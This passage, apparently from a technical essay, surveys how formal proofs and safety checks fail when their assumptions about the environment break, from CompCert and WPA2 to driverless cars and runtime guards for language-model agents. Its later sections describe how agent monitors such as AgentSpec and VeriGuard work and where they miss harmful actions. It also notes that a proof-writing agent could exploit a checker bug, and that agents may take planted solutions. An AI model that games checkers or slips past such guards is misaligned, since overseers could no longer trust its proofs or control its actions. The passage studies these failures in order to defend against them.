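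The study covers three research prototypes and concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems in the operating system or hardware. Its findings are still encouraging in practice, because the faulty boundary code was typically only a few hundred lines long and a test kit aimed at the boundary detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A verified compiler

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Researchers generated random C programs, compiled them with 11 compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program.

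CompCert's proof did not cover every stage of the compiler. Six of its bugs were in unverified code that processes the source program, and one of these made a compiled program evaluate −1 as greater than 1. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors in the verified optimization stage, where every other compiler in the study had some.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed bugs that people had found in CompCert. None was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. For example, CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order.

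Two other errors look more like the environment-modeling problem. CompCert's original proof covered programs compiled in one piece, but most large C programs consist of many files. When researchers extended the proof to separate files, they found that CompCert 2.4 could compile such programs incorrectly. In their example, one file sets x to 1, then sets it to 0 through a pointer that another file defines, and prints x + x. The program should print 0, but the compiled version printed 2.

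The second error was in the model of a processor. On a chip called the KVX, one kind of load instruction returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. A version of CompCert for this chip treated every address outside the program's own data as invalid. But the chip checks whole pages of memory, so an address just past the end of the data may be valid, and the load then returns whatever is stored there. Monniaux and Boulmé note that the proofs succeeded with the wrong model. The developers corrected it by letting the instruction return an undefined value, which stands for any value and so over-approximates the real chip's behavior.

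### Wi-Fi encryption

In 2017, nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used a protocol called WPA2. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Two other researchers then found a way to read the traffic anyway:

1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
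2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again, which resets the packet numbers.
4. The device encrypts new packets with the same key and the same numbers as earlier ones.

The key and the packet number together determine a string of bits, k, which the device combines with the packet's contents. If it encrypts two packets, p₁ and p₂, with the same k, then

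c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. The attacker can record both encrypted packets, c₁ and c₂. Anyone who also knows or guesses the contents of p₁ can calculate p₂ without ever learning the key.

Both proved properties therefore remained true during the attack. The model had no event for installing a key, so a proof about it could not show that a device might install the same key twice. The same fault can occur without an attacker if background noise destroys the device's reply.

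*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack, and proved that certain countermeasures prevent it. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and its mechanisms interact, so the earlier modelers had to leave something out. The later modelers knew from the attack what to include.

### Wrong specifications and faulty checkers

Cases from 2026 include more errors in specifications and a few in proof-checking software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that contain formally verified code. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging app's encryption.

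Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, and the libraries' maker, Cryspen, disagree about the rest. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Cryspen as writing that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The firm's later paper, *The Verification Facade* (2026), counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects and listed wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes.

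An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Monniaux and Boulmé show how a typing error can make an axiom unsound. If an engineer means to assume a natural number below 10 but types "below 0", no such number exists, and every statement becomes provable. Whether this is a bug "in the verified code" depends on where the boundary of that code is drawn, but a user who relies on the proof is at risk either way. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that being precise about such guarantees is important and that the company had started revising its documentation.

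*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Every proof succeeded, but the software still had defects. One function for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so the proof could not reveal it, but tests against known answers did.

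*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, used AI agents to look for bad specifications. An agent had to prove that the reference program violated a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicted another specification. The agents found 38 defects in 9 of 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex found 30. Seven specifications in one project failed because they omitted a condition on the permitted inputs. The method finds specifications that are too strong, but it would miss one that is too weak, like IronFleet's.

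An AI agent also found faults in code that the proofs did not cover when it tested a compression library that its developers had verified in the proof language Lean. In more than 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and a denial-of-service fault in code that had no specification.

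The clearest failures inside the proof process are bugs in the checker. In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it, and three days later another researcher traced it to a bug. Lean (2026) explains in a release note that a malicious program could make the kernel, the core that checks every proof, accept any theorem. Lean's developers fixed the kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug, but an attacker could exploit a different Nanoda bug in the same proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug, also since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem.

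Such bugs have occurred before. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. They think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally exploit one without noticing and so believe a false theorem about a compiler. This is less reassuring when an AI agent writes the proof, because an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may find such a bug without anyone intending it.

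### Driverless cars and their design domains

The next three cases show how streets differ from what designers assume. Nobody had proved the cars safe, so these are not examples of a failed proof.

A driverless car's closest equivalent to an environment assumption is its operational design domain, the conditions its designers intend it to operate in. These typically include particular roads, a range of speeds, the weather and the time of day. If the car leaves its domain or develops a fault, it should bring itself to a safe stop, often by pulling over. A design domain specifies much less than the assumptions of a proof, because it covers places and conditions but little of what will happen there. All three cases occurred on streets where the companies normally operated.

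On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the software had mistaken the event for a side collision. Pulling over after a minor side collision gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is underneath.

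An engineering review by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise published in 2024, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car therefore detected the collision but not that a person was trapped, and its fallback injured her further. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stationary after a similar collision.

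A fallback also failed, in a different way, during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. The cut turned off traffic lights across the city and affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

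Waymo's cars recognized the dark traffic signals, and the designers had planned for them. But the designers had also assumed that few cars would need an answer from the support team at the same time, and the outage made many cars ask at once. Suppose a support team can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after an hour 600 requests are queued and a new one waits 15 minutes. This problem doesn't appear in outages small enough to keep requests below capacity, and Waymo says the procedure had worked well in smaller outages.

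Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. With this information, the cars will rely more on their own assessment of an intersection and less on quick answers from remote staff.

In the third case, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

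By Waymo's figures, the car nearly stopped in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car starting at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 miles per hour, could have stopped completely in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6. But even at that starting speed, the car would have hit the child if the child had appeared half a meter closer. At ordinary speeds, the designer still has to assume, as in the second view, that nobody will step out just ahead of the car.

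### Which kind of uncertainty?

Seshia's distinction between uncertainty about parameters, dynamics and variables applies to both the software and the cars. The Verdi bug in the table is simpler than the stack overflow. After a server had missed about 200 requests, the update it needed was too large for its message buffer, and the server crashed.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Kind of uncertainty | What the system noticed |
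|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi's message buffer | an update fits in the buffer | parameters | nothing until the crash |
| Waymo, power cut | few cars need confirmation at once | parameters | the dark signals |
| Chapar's repeated message | the network delivers each update once | dynamics | nothing |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | nobody steps out within the stopping distance | dynamics | the child, too late to stop |
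| WPA2 | installing the key does not affect security | variables | nothing |
| Cruise | nobody is under the car when it pulls over | variables | a collision, of the wrong type |

Some of these labels are debatable. If Waymo's designers never considered the length of the queue, the power cut should be classified under variables. The Cruise label is also debatable because the software tracked pedestrians in general but lost track of this one when her position mattered most.

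Problems with parameters were the easiest to repair. Verdi's developers enlarged the buffer, and a company can test its support team against a citywide outage. Caution about dynamics is much easier for a server than for a car. A server can allow for repeated messages with almost no extra work, by numbering them and ignoring any number it has already seen, while a car can allow for hidden children only by driving much more slowly. For WPA2, more caution about what was already in the model would not have helped, because the model left out the packet numbers.

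These cases don't show how often assumptions fail, because hardly anyone counts the times they hold. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are an exception, but the company did not say how many involved a long wait. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little data there was.

The cases are also not a random sample. Bug hunters look where they expect to find bugs, and people film cars that block traffic rather than cars that cross a dark intersection without trouble. A broken assumption that does no harm usually leaves no record. Chapar's servers could have accepted repeated messages for years without anyone noticing, as long as no newer update had changed the same data. The equal numbers in the table don't show which kind of uncertainty causes the most failures, since a different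 choice of cases would change them.

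## Can an agent notice what its model leaves out?

The Cruise car's camera had the trapped woman's legs in view, but nothing in the software represented a person under the car. Monitors and fallbacks respond only to what the software represents. A designer therefore has to decide what the agent should assume when it has no information, and most agent programs assume that nothing is there.

### When silence counts as "no"

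The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named this rule the closed-world assumption in 1978, in work on databases. An airline's timetable lists the flights that exist, so a traveler who finds no direct flight between two cities concludes that there isn't one. In general, if a set of facts K does not imply a simple statement p, the rule adds ¬p to K.

The rule is sensible when somebody keeps the list complete, but it can fail when knowledge is partial. Suppose K contains only the statement that the left sensor or the right sensor has failed. K does not imply that the left one has failed, or that the right one has, so the rule adds that both are working, which contradicts K.

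Programs usually apply the rule through negation as failure. To evaluate "not p", the programming language Prolog tries to prove p, and treats "not p" as true if every attempt fails. The cruise-control agent uses the same kind of negation. Its code, which Ferrando and colleagues published, contains a rule that amounts to

can_accelerate ← safe, not driver_accelerates, not driver_brakes

The condition "not driver_brakes" is true whenever the agent holds no belief that the driver is braking. The program therefore cannot distinguish a driver who is not braking from a failed pedal sensor. If the driver brakes after the sensor has failed, the car may keep accelerating for as long as the agent holds the belief "safe". Verification does not reveal the problem, because "safe" with no pedal pressed is an ordinary input.

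The predicate "safe" has the opposite effect because, as in the first view, the car does not accelerate when the distance sensor reports nothing. The designer could treat the brake pedal the same way by requiring a positive report that the driver has released it. But if each of the four predicates could be true, false or unreported, the model checker would have to handle 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs at every step instead of 16.

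### Conditions that nobody lists

Even an agent with perfect sensors has to assume that its actions will work. It is hard to state every condition an action needs to succeed, a difficulty John McCarthy called the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat must have oars, the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak. Someone can always think of another condition, so a rower who tried to check them all would never set off.

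McCarthy replaced the list with the single condition that nothing abnormal prevents the crossing, and assumed no more abnormalities than the known facts require. This lets the rower set off, but it treats an unknown leak as nonexistent, much as the closed-world assumption would.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) starts from the same problem, that there is no natural limit on which variables could be relevant. Its system uses a language model to choose relevant variables for each situation, then builds a small probabilistic model of them. The probabilistic model is coherent only about the variables it contains, so it omits a leak if the language model does not include one.

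Researchers in automated planning use "closed-world assumption" in a broader sense. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the assumption that designers know all relevant characteristics of the environment before deployment. This goes beyond Reiter's rule, which fills in missing facts within a fixed vocabulary, by assuming that the vocabulary itself is complete.

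### Three kinds of departure

The 10-liter water tank from the fourth view shows what a monitor can detect. Its model contains only the level, the flow and the time.

| Departure from the model | Example | What a monitor needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A known variable has an unexpected value | the gauge reads 12 liters | one reading and a permitted range |
| A known variable follows new rules | a worn valve lets in more water than the controller ordered, though every level is normal | a prediction and at least two readings |
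| Something has no variable | the tank leaks, or detergent gets into the water | a large enough effect on the level, the flow or the time |

The model has no variable for the leak, but the leak makes the level lower than predicted. Suppose each reading may be off by 0.1 liters and readings arrive every 2 seconds. The change between two readings can then differ from the prediction by 0.2 liters when nothing is wrong. A leak of 0.09 liters per second removes only 0.18 liters between successive readings, so comparing them can miss it. Comparing readings 20 seconds apart would always reveal the leak, because it would have removed 1.8 liters, far more than the possible 0.2-liter error. Even then, the monitor could not distinguish a leak from a weak valve or a drifting gauge. No such comparison would reveal the detergent, which changes none of the three variables.

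The proof that the tank never overflows still holds despite the leak, because losing water cannot cause an overflow. Unmodeled things are more dangerous when their first effect on a modeled variable is the harm itself. When the robot drives into the glass door, the first sign of the door in its data is that the robot has stopped moving.

Seshia recognizes that an engineer cannot guarantee a property about objects nobody has listed, and suggests a weaker one. The engineer requires only that, for the next few seconds, the car not touch any object its sensors currently detect, rather than that it never touch any object. A monitor can check this, but Seshia notes that the substitution is sound only if the weaker property implies the original over those seconds. It does in the lane-change example, because the sensor covers the whole scene. It does not with the glass door, because the weaker property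 stays true even during the collision.

### Hidden changes in games

DARPA's SAIL-ON program, which ran from 2019 to 2023, tested whether agents could handle changes that their designers had not foreseen. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the same people had often designed both an agent and its tests, so the changes were not truly unforeseen. SAIL-ON therefore separated six evaluation teams from ten agent teams and kept the changes secret. Agents played games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, or classified images and human activities.

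The evaluators sorted changes into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, for example, a change to the objects could add columns to the board, and a change to the environment could push every piece forward one square every three turns.

Each trial began with familiar tasks. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change, which then stayed in place. They counted a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reported novelty after the change and never before it. They also recorded how many tasks the agent needed to detect it. To score recovery, they compared the agent with a baseline that had no method for handling novelty:

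reaction = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

improvement = agent's score after ÷ (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

If the baseline wins 75% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, the agent's reaction score is 0.8 and its improvement score is 0.67. An improvement score of 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline.

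*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, one of the program's agents. HYDRA is designed to compare events with the predictions of its planning model. When they differ, it looks for changes to the model that would explain the difference.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* that their agent was the best on most measures in a mid-program evaluation on Monopoly. It played 100 games per trial against three standard opponents and won 76% of games before any change.

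| What changed | Trials correctly detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won after the change (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as rents or mortgage rates | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Classes, such as new kinds of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Representation, such as the positions of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent tracked attributes such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and it detected changes to them most often. It detected fewer than half of the new classes, and its play collapsed when they were hard. The last row is an exception. The agent's model already included positions, yet the agent missed most changes to them and still won about as often as before, or more often.

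Holder and colleagues conclude from the program that, in general, recovery does not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents kept winning because the change did not affect their strategy. That is good enough for Monopoly, but an agent that relies on a proof still needs to detect the change, because its good results may continue for a while after the proof has stopped applying.

People notice such changes much more reliably than agents do. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applied eight changes to five kinds of Angry Birds task and tested 47 people who were not experienced players. Depending on the type of change, people correctly detected it in 90% to 100% of trials, usually in the first changed task. The best agent tested for detection did so in 27% to 65% of trials and took between 3 and 12 tasks on average.

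The comparison favors the people, because the researchers asked them after every task whether they had noticed anything new, while the agents' detectors monitored only the success rate. The agents were also simple baselines, not the ones built for SAIL-ON. People did worst with a stronger updraft, which they could not see until a bird flew through it. They adapted to it equally well whether or not they reported noticing it.

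Helpful changes can be especially hard to notice. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a maze in which deadly lava became harmless, opening a shorter path. DreamerV2, a standard learning agent used for comparison, did not adapt, probably because it had learned to avoid lava and nothing on its usual route had changed.

### Agents built on language models

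Language-model agents bring much broader knowledge to an unfamiliar situation, but they still miss or mishandle changes. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Its software, AGNI, examines successful attempts at a task, finds an assumption they relied on, and makes it false, for example by making a folder read-only. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and another one works. The instructions do not mention the change.

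The agents' average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on a second, and from 56% to 40% on a third. On the first set, telling the agents what had changed recovered an average of 72% of the loss. Most of that loss therefore came from having to discover and interpret the change, and the rest came from the altered tasks being harder.

Singh and colleagues also used a language model to judge how far each attempt got on that first set. The table compares two of the agents.

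| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 worked out what had changed much less often. In general, the weaker models were more likely to retry an approach that had already failed.

These conditions make the changes easy to notice. The agents encountered the changed component in more than 90% of attempts, and a terminal usually prints an error message when a command fails, whereas a glass door gives no such signal. The task selection also favors GPT-5.5, because the researchers used that model to create the changes and kept only those it overcame at least once.

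Training on altered tasks helps. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on equal numbers of tasks with and without AGNI's changes. It then succeeded on 29.5% of altered tasks it had not seen, compared with 11.1% after training on unaltered tasks alone. But AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the result does not show how the model would handle other kinds of novelty.

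In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of attempts on one set of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in 0.5% of attempts. On terminal tasks, three models found the planted solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

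Ignoring a planted solution doesn't invalidate a proof, because the solution is an unexpected opportunity rather than a failed assumption. An agent might also notice the solution but decide that using it would be cheating, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from not noticing. Still, more reasoning raised the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions on the terminal tasks from 11% to 37%, which suggests that at least some of the time it ignored them because it hadn't thought about what it had seen.

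### When can any detector work?

An agent could also try to recognize unfamiliar inputs directly, before anything goes wrong. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. They train a detector on familiar inputs and expect it to flag all others, although it has seen no examples of them.

If an unfamiliar situation produces exactly the same readings as a familiar one, a detector that uses only those readings cannot tell them apart. The robot's readings in front of the glass door are the same as in an open corridor, so no amount of training will help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every case if they may overlap with familiar ones.

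*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that knowing only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap doesn't guarantee that they can be told apart. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two, and a new input may fall on either side.

Garov and Chaudhuri then show which further assumptions make detection possible. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. The detector can then accept the inputs within τ of a familiar example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input and wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as it collects more examples. Detection is also possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

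If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be enormous. Suppose each reading ranges from 0 to 10, τ is 1, and distance means the largest difference in any single reading. Covering the whole range takes at least 5 examples for one reading, 15,625 for six readings and about 95 trillion for twenty. A camera image contains many thousands of readings, so practical detectors first reduce it to a smaller set of features. Two very different objects may then have similar features.

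Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. They find that detection is learnable when images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, as may be the case for a mattress on a motorway. But the gap τ is an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen yet.

### Counting novelty that nobody chose

None of these experiments shows how often agents would notice novelty in ordinary use, because researchers chose the changes in each one. SAIL-ON hid its changes from the agents' designers, but the evaluators could introduce only changes that their test environments could represent. AGNI alters only things that successful attempts relied on.

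A field study could answer the question. The designers would first finalize the agent's environment model and give a copy to an independent group. The agent would then work in a real building for months while the group recorded everything that departed from the model, including harmless departures. The group would count how many of these the agent reported in time to act. It would also count false alarms, since an agent that constantly raised the alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

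The observers would miss some departures too, but two teams working separately could estimate how many. Suppose one team finds 60 departures, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all departures, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 80, so both missed about 20. If the agent reported 40 of the 80, its overall detection rate would be between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the other 20 it noticed.

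This estimate assumes that the teams miss things independently. If both relied on cameras, both might miss the glass door, and the estimated total would be too low. At least one team should therefore use sensors that the agent lacks, such as ultrasonic sensors, which can detect glass.

The study would also have to be long. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of departures would require the agent to notice about 300 in a row. If a departure occurred every 1,000 hours, encountering 300 would take one robot 34 years of continuous operation, or 100 robots about four months.

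## Do agents in software environments escape the problem?

An agent built on a large language model acts through tool calls, each of which names a function and supplies arguments of fixed types, such as an order number and an amount. Its engineers can therefore list everything it is able to ask for, whereas nobody can list everything that might stand in a robot's corridor. Software agents should be the most likely case in which verification can avoid doubtful assumptions about the world.

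*Soteria* (2026), a planning system for such agents, gives every tool a contract consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. A program can check the precondition and refuse any call that violates it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints on a language model by how strongly the surrounding program enforces them. A "prompt-only" constraint is an instruction that nothing checks. A "code-checked" constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing any violation. A "capability-bound" constraint is one that the model has no means to break, as when an agent cannot call a deletion tool because it has none. The last two kinds hold even if the model ignores its instructions.

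### A rule that holds whatever the model does

For example, a refund agent might have three tools, one that reads an order, one that asks the customer to approve a payment, and one that pays. The rule is "confirm before paying". A small program, the gate, receives every tool call first and keeps a list of unused approvals. It lets a payment through only if the list contains an approval for the same order, amount and account, and then deletes that approval.

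The proof is a short induction. At the start there are no payments, so the rule holds. Reading an order or asking for approval makes no payment. A payment goes through only if a matching approval exists, and it uses that approval up. So after any number of calls, every payment has its own earlier approval. The proof assumes nothing about the language model, so it holds even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control. Like the proofs in the first view, it covers every possible choice, but it is about the calls rather than the agent's beliefs.

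*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a similar agent that tries to refund $127 for order 4821. The paper's monitor blocks the payment because the customer has not yet shipped the item back. Suppose instead that the item has arrived and the refund is due, but a support worker is handling the same request.

| Time | Event | Refund due in the agent's copy of the record | Refund really due |
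|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the order | $127 | $127 |
| 10:00:05 | The agent asks the customer to approve $127 | $127 | $127 |
| 10:00:40 | The support worker refunds $127 | $127 | $0 |
| 10:01:30 | The customer, who has not noticed the refund, approves | $127 | $0 |
| 10:01:31 | The gate finds the approval, and the agent pays | $127 | $0 |

The customer receives $254, and the rule has held throughout. The gate cannot detect the problem because the worker's payment went through a different program. *Soteria* calls a run "conformant" if it obeys the rules and every call meets its precondition, and "useful" if the environment ends up in the intended state. This run is conformant but not useful. The contracts in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also constrain only the agent's tool calls, so "the order record is current" would have to appear in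 them as an assumption about the environment.

### Closing the gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as reading a state in one step and acting on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between. Language models make the gap longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that an agent using a web browser may need seconds or more to choose its next action, while the page can keep changing.

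Rereading the order just before paying lowers the risk that the agent acts on outdated information. If other people change the order at random about once an hour, the chance of a change during the 91 seconds between reading and paying is about 2.5%. If the agent rereads the order 0.2 seconds before paying, the chance falls to about one in 18,000. To remove the gap entirely, the payment service has to check that the refund is still due and pay it in a single step that no other change can interrupt.

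The engineer must then decide what the service should check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two options using an agent that promotes a data snapshot into use. A version check refuses the action if anything in the record has changed since the agent read it. A predicate check refuses only if the facts that govern the action have changed. A routine audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe.

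A version check would also block the refund after someone corrected the spelling of the customer's street. A predicate check would avoid this false alarm, but the engineer would have to know every fact that matters to a refund. This is the same choice as before between a cautious model and a precise one, but caution is much less of a drawback here because the agent can read the record again.

An agent can check the relevant facts and act on them in a single step when one database holds them all. *Atomicity for Agents* explains that browsers offer no such operation for web pages, so a click the agent chose for one version of a page takes effect on whatever version is there when the click arrives. Checking for changes immediately before each click reduces the risk but cannot remove it.

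The database can also be wrong even when it is up to date. If a warehouse worker scans an empty box as a returned phone, the phone is marked "received" and every check passes. Barke and Murali mention a simpler version, in which the instructions tell an agent to issue refunds but none of its tools reports whether the item has come back.

### Effects that bypass the checks

The gate's proof needs two more assumptions: every effect passes through the gate, and each tool does what its contract says.

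Barke and Murali show how checking an agent's log against a rule can miss a harmful action. Suppose the log records only the reading and sending of emails, and the rule is that the agent replies to each message from a certain sender. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule, because the log doesn't record the leak. They suggest forbidding everything the engineer has not explicitly allowed, which works for any action the enforcing program can intercept. Developers also have to secure the environment the agent runs in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training, on the company's latest models while staff strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

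The second assumption can fail even when a tool works normally. *ToolGate* (2026) describes software that checks a tool's precondition, runs the tool and then checks the result. If the result fails the check, the software leaves its own record of the state unchanged, marks the tool as failed and tries another. This is reasonable for a search tool, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a response can time out after the change has gone through. If that happens to a payment, the money has moved but the software's record doesn't show it, and a second payment tool could pay again. This fault lies at the edge of the verified part, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported.

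### AgentSpec: rules that run before each action

Three published systems show how researchers state guarantees for agents of this kind. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. One rule runs before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, to run a preset action or to have the language model reconsider.

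The paper defines exactly how a rule changes the agent's run, but its evidence for safety comes from experiments, not a theorem. The main assumption is that each check returns the right answer. The checks are Python functions that a person or a language model writes. For example, the paper suggests detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as "rm". That search would miss a program that deletes the file with Python's own removal function. The tool's input is precisely typed as text, but that text can contain any program.

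In 750 tests that asked a coding agent to do something risky, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The researchers found that 58 of the 89 unflagged attempts did not contain the intended flaw. Excluding those 58 leaves 364 attempts, of which the rules caught 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were code that can leak secrets through side effects such as timing. About one in six of the flagged programs was harmless.

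These rules had an advantage because the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same risks. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Handwritten rules for a simulated household robot eliminated every hazardous action in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

### VeriGuard: a proof about the policy code

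Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a rule in ordinary language, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. A language model writes a Python function, the policy, that will allow or block each action. It also writes formal conditions that the policy must meet. The system resolves ambiguities, by asking the user if possible, and tests the policy. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

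{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the condition C_pre holds when the policy p starts, p will finish and C_post will hold when it does.

This proof covers only the policy. It assumes that the formal conditions express what the user meant, which Miculicich and colleagues say the user must check by hand. It also assumes that the policy receives the right inputs, which a second use of a language model extracts from the agent's text while the agent is running. In an example from the instructions for writing policies, a request to email two people gives an address for one and only a name for the other, yet the sample output contains addresses for both. A correct policy would then approve or block a guessed address. The same problem arises in the first view when a verified agent acts on a false belief.

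In tests of VeriGuard, four kinds of attack on undefended agents succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on which of four language models the agent used. No attacks succeeded against agents using VeriGuard, or when a language model was simply asked whether each action complied with the policy. But agents using VeriGuard completed more of their legitimate tasks, between 57% and 85% compared with 40% to 68% for agents using the language-model check.

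In a further experiment, the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time. The attack rate reached zero before they added the formal proof, so these tests cannot show how much the proof contributes to safety. Any benefit would come on inputs that the tests did not include.

### Lean4Agent: a proof that the steps fit together

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's workflow, a graph of the steps it should follow, before the agent runs. A language model annotates each step with preconditions and postconditions. The proof language Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one workflow for repairing software, the check found that the step meant to verify the repair had no access to evidence it needed from an earlier step.

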